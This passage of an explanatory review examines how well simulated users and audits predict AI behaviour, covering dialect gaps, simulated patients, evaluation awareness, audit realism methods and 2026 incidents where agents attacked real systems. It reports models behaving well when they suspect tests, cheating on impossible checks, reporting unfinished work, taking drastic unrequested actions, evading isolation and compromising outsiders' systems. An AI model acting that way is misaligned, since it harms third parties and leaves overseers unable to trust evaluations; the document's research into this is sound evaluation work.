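The people in this study were playing a role too. They had no luggage or money at stake, so real customers might be angrier or more persistent. Participants also had to look in the instructions to find out what they had bought, which a real customer would already know. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had played their roles poorly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject the tersest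 or most careless people, those who remained would resemble the simulators more than typical customers do.

### Differences between groups of people

A simulator that is accurate on average may still be a poor stand-in for some groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, who each did four tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also the simulated customer.

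The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent had never completed in five simulated runs to those it had always completed. This selection set the agent's average success with simulated customers at 50 per cent. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success with simulated customers and its success with real people at each level.

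| Participants | Agent's success with them | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

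On average, the simulation estimated success about correctly for speakers of Standard American English but overestimated it by about 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference in success between the two groups remained significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not significant.

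The study shows that one simulated customer cannot represent both groups, because a single success rate cannot match two different ones. It cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap, because the first group was white and the second was black, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of US participants. Much of this gap could come from how they chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in six. Selecting tasks with five failures picks out such unlucky runs, so the agent would succeed more often in new trials even with the same simulator. The same effect makes simulation look too optimistic on the easiest tasks. It inflates every group's calibration error but does not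 explain why some groups' errors are larger.

The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was mainly responsible for the failure in 62 per cent of the conversations with people and 40 per cent of those with simulated users. A developer relying on simulation would therefore spend too much effort on fixing the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it handle confused or incomplete requests. However, some of the human errors probably came from misreading the task instructions, and real customers have no such instructions.

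### Patients and medical advice

In a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues compared three ways of testing language models that give the public medical advice. When given a written description of a case directly, the models usually identified a relevant condition. Members of the public who used the same models identified one much less often, and did no better than a control group who used other sources. Simulated users did better with the models than real people did, so a test with simulated users would have hidden much of the difficulty real people had.

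The models had the same medical knowledge in all three tests, so most of the loss must have occurred in the conversation. A person may leave out a key symptom, or may see the right answer among several and choose another. A simulated user that describes every symptom clearly and accepts good advice won't reproduce these errors. The participants were also role-playing from written descriptions, which can't convey everything that someone with a real headache knows about it.

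Simulators can also fail by making patients too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in health questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times more. On a depression questionnaire, nearly every simulated patient with a high score reported all of the first eight symptoms, while only about half of comparable real people did.

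This uniformity can make a test useless for some purposes. When simulated patients knew only how severe their depression should be, they had almost all of the eight symptoms. An AI interviewer that listened carefully would then score no better than one that ticked every symptom without listening. When the simulated patients instead acted out a real person's answers, 18.8 per cent of the symptoms were absent. The careful interviewer then judged 96 to 98 per cent of symptoms correctly, compared with only 81 per cent for ticking every symptom. In Brunswik's terms, the first set of patients was an unrepresentative sample, even if each patient sounded natural.

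### Whether better simulators help

More capable models do not reliably simulate people more faithfully. In the τ-bench study, newer GPT models tended to resemble people more, with the index rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One possible reason is that developers train these models to be clear, patient and helpful, while many customers are the opposite.

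Telling a model to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, show doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human figure of 11 per cent. But the share showing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human figure of 6 per cent, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulators names and home cities from particular countries. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan ones.

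Training a model to imitate users may work better. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 imitated users little better than a far smaller untuned model, while a small model trained to pass as a particular person did better. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators' ratings of AI assistants correlated better with real users' ratings when the simulators had been trained than when they had only received instructions. Trained simulators may still not make good customers for τ-bench, where the four specialised models had indexes between 46.9 and 67.2.

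Developers also need a way to tell which simulator is better. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index scored the normal users above the faulty ones only about 55 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. The researchers were testing agents that build things such as web apps and games, which the index was not designed for. Their own measures detected all ten faults, but they had developed those measures in response to gaps that the faults exposed.

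One fault caused simulated users to leave before they had checked the work, yet it made them look more realistic on some measures. The normal simulators talked for longer than real users, so cutting their conversations short brought the length closer to the human average. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators and found that the one that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like real users.

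The ranking of agents matters most when choosing between them, but neither τ-bench study could test the ranking with people because each had its participants use only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. That set could not be very small, because reliably distinguishing success rates of 60 and 50 per cent takes hundreds of conversations with each agent.

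## AI models that can tell a test from real use

A language model may work out that someone is testing it, much as the Dutch doctors knew they were being examined. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model can infer the test without being told, from details of the simulation such as customer messages that read as if another language model wrote them.

Evaluation awareness makes tests of what a model tends to do less reliable, and affects tests of what it can do to a lesser extent. A model that solves a hard equation has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test. It might fail on purpose to hide an ability, but it cannot fake one it lacks. A test of tendencies might check whether a model will delete a colleague's files to finish its own task sooner. Nearly any model can leave the files alone, so one that recognises the test can pass by behaving well until the test is over.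 Anthropic warns that developers can overestimate a model's safety for this reason.

Suppose a model deletes the files in 10 per cent of real tasks, but in only 1 per cent of the tasks it identifies as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will delete the files in 2.8 per cent of all tests, and the developer will underestimate the real rate by almost three-quarters. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

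### Saying, sorting and acting

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. They can read a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before it acts, and count how often the model writes that it suspects a test. They can show it transcripts of tests and of real use and ask it to tell them apart. Or they can change the evidence that a situation is real and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

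Counting stated suspicions probably underestimates how often a model recognises a test, because it need not write down everything that affects its actions. Asking the model to sort transcripts probably gives too high a figure, since it may notice a clue only when told to look for one. The gap between unprompted and prompted recognition can be wide. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulated security tasks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed to check whether models would attack outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified a test of its conduct 45 per cent of the time.

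Needham and colleagues systematically studied whether models can detect tests, and gave their main result in the paper's title, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this research and adds that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the precise purpose of a test from its transcript. Larger models seem to be better at detecting tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025).

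A model can also represent the distinction internally without expressing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best probe rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. But the two kinds of prompt may differ in subject and wording, and a probe could detect those differences even if the model does not use them.

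A model might recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in real use, so neither its stated suspicion of being tested nor its ability to tell tests from real use shows that a test is misleading. Only a change in behaviour between the two can show that, and such changes are harder to study than suspicion or recognition.

### Realism win rate

Much of the recent work uses Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. One language model, the auditor, invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the output of the computer tools. The model under test tries to do what the user asks, and a third model then scores the transcript for misconduct.

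Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how realistic such audits look by giving a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was the test. They used pairs because a model's ratings of individual transcripts were unreliable, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelling real coding sessions as tests. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic than the real transcript. It would be 50 per cent if the judge could only guess, and zero if the judge always identified the audit.

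Kissane and colleagues then gave the auditor instructions, tool definitions and program code from actual deployments. They used five scenarios in which a user asks for a bug fix, one of the automatic checks is impossible to pass, and the user forbids any change to the checks. The model can admit failure or cheat. With this material, the average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

The rate of cheating did not change significantly. Sonnet 4.5 may not adjust this behaviour when it suspects a test. But each condition had only 50 audits, so a change of 10 percentage points could easily have been missed, and the improved audits still looked more like tests than real sessions did. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when almost certain which situation it is in. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits, though that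 difference was also very uncertain.

Real material helped much less when the scenario was strange. In one audit, the model learned that its operators were about to shut it down and that it could prevent this. Adding real material alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more plausible detail raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 per cent. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a similar failure with ordinary chat. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but the structure of the story and the harmful request still made the audit recognisable.

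Some of this suspicion may not make a test less valid. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a request for help with a crime looks like a test wherever it appears, the model will be equally wary in real use, so the audit still represents real use. Clumsy tool output in the audit has no counterpart in real use, so it can produce caution that disappears after release.

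### Better simulators and real interfaces

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of making audits harder to recognise. In one, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool output, and a copy of the model under test explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the tested model chooses between the two versions. In the main experiment, the auditor did this for four drafts at once, revised each twice, and used the winner of a knockout tournament.

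Their other method, DISH, changes the interface by running the tested model inside a real coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It intercepts the traffic so that the auditor still controls what the model sees. The model then gets the instructions and tools it would have in real use.

| Realism win rate | 149 scenarios, ordinary audit | 149 scenarios, refined actions | Coding scenarios, ordinary audit | Coding scenarios, real interface |
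|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Refinement helped with every model, but none came near 50 per cent. The real interface made a statistically significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, partly because there were just 12 coding scenarios, each in two wordings. In the coding scenarios, combining the methods gave the highest win rate for every model.

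A low win rate makes tests look slightly easier to detect than they are, because a model under test has no real conversation to compare with the one it sees. If a model's judgements of realism follow bell curves of equal width for tests and real sessions, a win rate of 10 per cent means it could classify single transcripts with about 82 per cent accuracy, given equal numbers of each. At a win rate of 26 per cent, accuracy falls to about 68 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the improvement in win rate from 2 to 7 per cent corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 93 to 85 per cent.

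The measure also favours critique refinement, because copies of the tested model criticised the drafts, chose among them and then judged the finished audits. Part of the gain could therefore come from fitting the simulation to one model's idea of realism. The gain seems at least partly real, since the models also stated suspicion less often during the refined audits. Using the real interface did not reduce stated suspicion. Repeating the comparison with a judge from another developer could show how much of the improvement remains under a different judge.

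The gap remains even when audits use realistic tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues began some audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Although the tasks were the same, neither method alone brought the win rate to 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

### Different misconduct and lost purposes

Refining the audits to make them more realistic raised measured misconduct for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lowered it for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It usually did this when there was documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to keep quiet, and nobody sensible to contact. The refined audits rarely combined all three, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead.

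Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. Ordinary audits tended to make the harmful request obvious, and the model refused it. Refined audits placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and the model complied more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its own reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user or, during a long task, reported work it had not done.

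These changes do not show that the models behaved worse because they were less likely to suspect a test. The refined audits were subtler and longer, so they gave the models different incentives to misbehave. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to keep the incentives the same and change only the clues that reveal the test.

Refinement also made some audits stray from their purpose. Judges scored how closely each audit followed its original instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and it fell less for the other models. The cause seems to be GPT-5.5's advice to the auditor. About 9 per cent of its critiques kept the audit's purpose in view, compared with 49 per cent of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as critic in ten audits of GPT-5.5, the audits kept to their purpose again.

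To test whether a model will resist shutdown, a developer needs a scenario in which somebody tries to shut it down. If the shutdown attempt is the least realistic part of the audit, a critic asked only to improve realism will advise removing it. The win rate still improved among audits that followed their instructions, so drift from the instructions does not explain the whole gain.

Developers can instead use the computing time to search more widely. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try different approaches, which took about as much computing time as refinement. Its worst finding for each scenario was more serious than anything refinement produced on average, but the audits looked less real. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic attempts had a win rate of 18 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for refinement on the same scenarios.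 Searching widely is better for finding misconduct that a model will show in some situation, but realism matters more if the developer fears that the model is behaving well because it is being tested.

### Replaying real work

Developers can also build tests from real conversations. LURE, which Ivanov and Africa introduced in 2026, replays a record of an agent's actual work and adds a test request at the end. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes real conversations without identifying details, cuts them off partway, and has a new model write the next reply. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in these simulations as in real traffic.

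Replaying past conversations with a new model comes close to Brunswik's sampling of everyday situations, but the replay is realistic only until the new model takes over. If it runs a command that the old model did not, someone has to invent the result. Ordinary conversations also contain few of the dangerous situations that developers worry about most, so even a large replay, like a large live trial, can miss rare but serious mistakes.

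Studying released models in real use avoids simulation, so there is no test for the models to notice. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2 per cent and of evading oversight in about another 2 per cent. But such a study comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it cannot show what the model would have done in situations that never arose.

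### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, several agents appeared to make the opposite error, treating real systems as part of a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each agent had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access open, and the agents got into real organisations' systems.

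Anthropic at first said that the agents had mistaken those systems for part of the exercise, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to model misbehavior. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

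| Model | Outcome | What it wrote about the systems it reached | When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, and the agent entered one company's database | Almost always that they were simulated | Hints that they were real changed its statements more than its actions |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | That they were a replica, until it recognised a real company | It rarely stopped unless the evidence was explicit |
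| Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's systems and obtained data | That the company was real but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to go on |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | That they were part of the exercise | Not done |

The agents described their targets as part of the exercise in two different ways. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and assumed that it had permission, while Mythos 5 wrote that its target was not real. A more obviously real environment might have stopped an agent that sincerely believed its target was not real, but it would not have corrected the mistaken assumption of permission.

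It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5's statements were sincere. Separate copies of the model judged each piece of output from the run on its own, and attributed 79 per cent of it to real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a sensible reason to expect a simulation. The copies also had to answer whether the output came from real systems, a question the original model often ignored.

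The edited replays are better evidence. Adding stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the system might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. A single line stating that the system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, though in 22 per cent of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the plan in 90 per cent of replays when it came last, but in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The model's actions depended more on explicit facts and recent instructions than on its stated estimate of whether anyone could get hurt.

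A model's written reasoning about its situation can also mislead the people supervising it. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in this incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not.

In a separate incident, AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person with no part in the test, and described that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the moment before this attempt without internet access, adding up to 16 facts showing that the person was real and unconnected with the exercise. With all 16 facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its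 task, but it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The same model gave the answers and took the actions, with the same facts, so asking a model what it believes cannot replace watching what it does. For some other models, how much their actions differed from their answers depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the person was real, instead of whether an attack would cause harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers.

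The same explanation does not fit OpenAI's July incident as easily. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents circumvented the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that they were trying to find a way past the evaluation. An agent that circumvents its isolation has at least some evidence that it has left the exercise, but these agents may still have believed that Hugging Face's systems were part of it.

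### Suspicions that push in opposite directions

To see how common such behaviour is, AISI built 100 simulated security tasks and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The rates were much lower for the newer Anthropic models, at 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

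Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of this improvement was real. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their conduct was being tested. They may have behaved well because of the test, which would make them look safer than they are. GPT-6 Astra may instead look more dangerous than it is. It correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked partly because it saw no one to harm.

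Making a test more realistic can raise or lower the measured rate of misconduct. Using Gram, an auditing system for Google's Gemini agents, Lindner and colleagues (2026) found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero.

Anthropic's own simulations had the same difficulty. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. These rates are much higher than AISI's, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity. Mythos 5 did worst of the three in both sets of tests, but neither set shows how often a developer could expect harmful actions in real use.

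Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output states that nothing is real. Mythos 5's output described a real person as not real, and OpenAI found similar reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. At that rate, about 7,600 of every million real sessions would contain such reasoning, and in those sessions a model might apply any separate standards it has for simulations. Such reasoning does not mean that the model will do harm.
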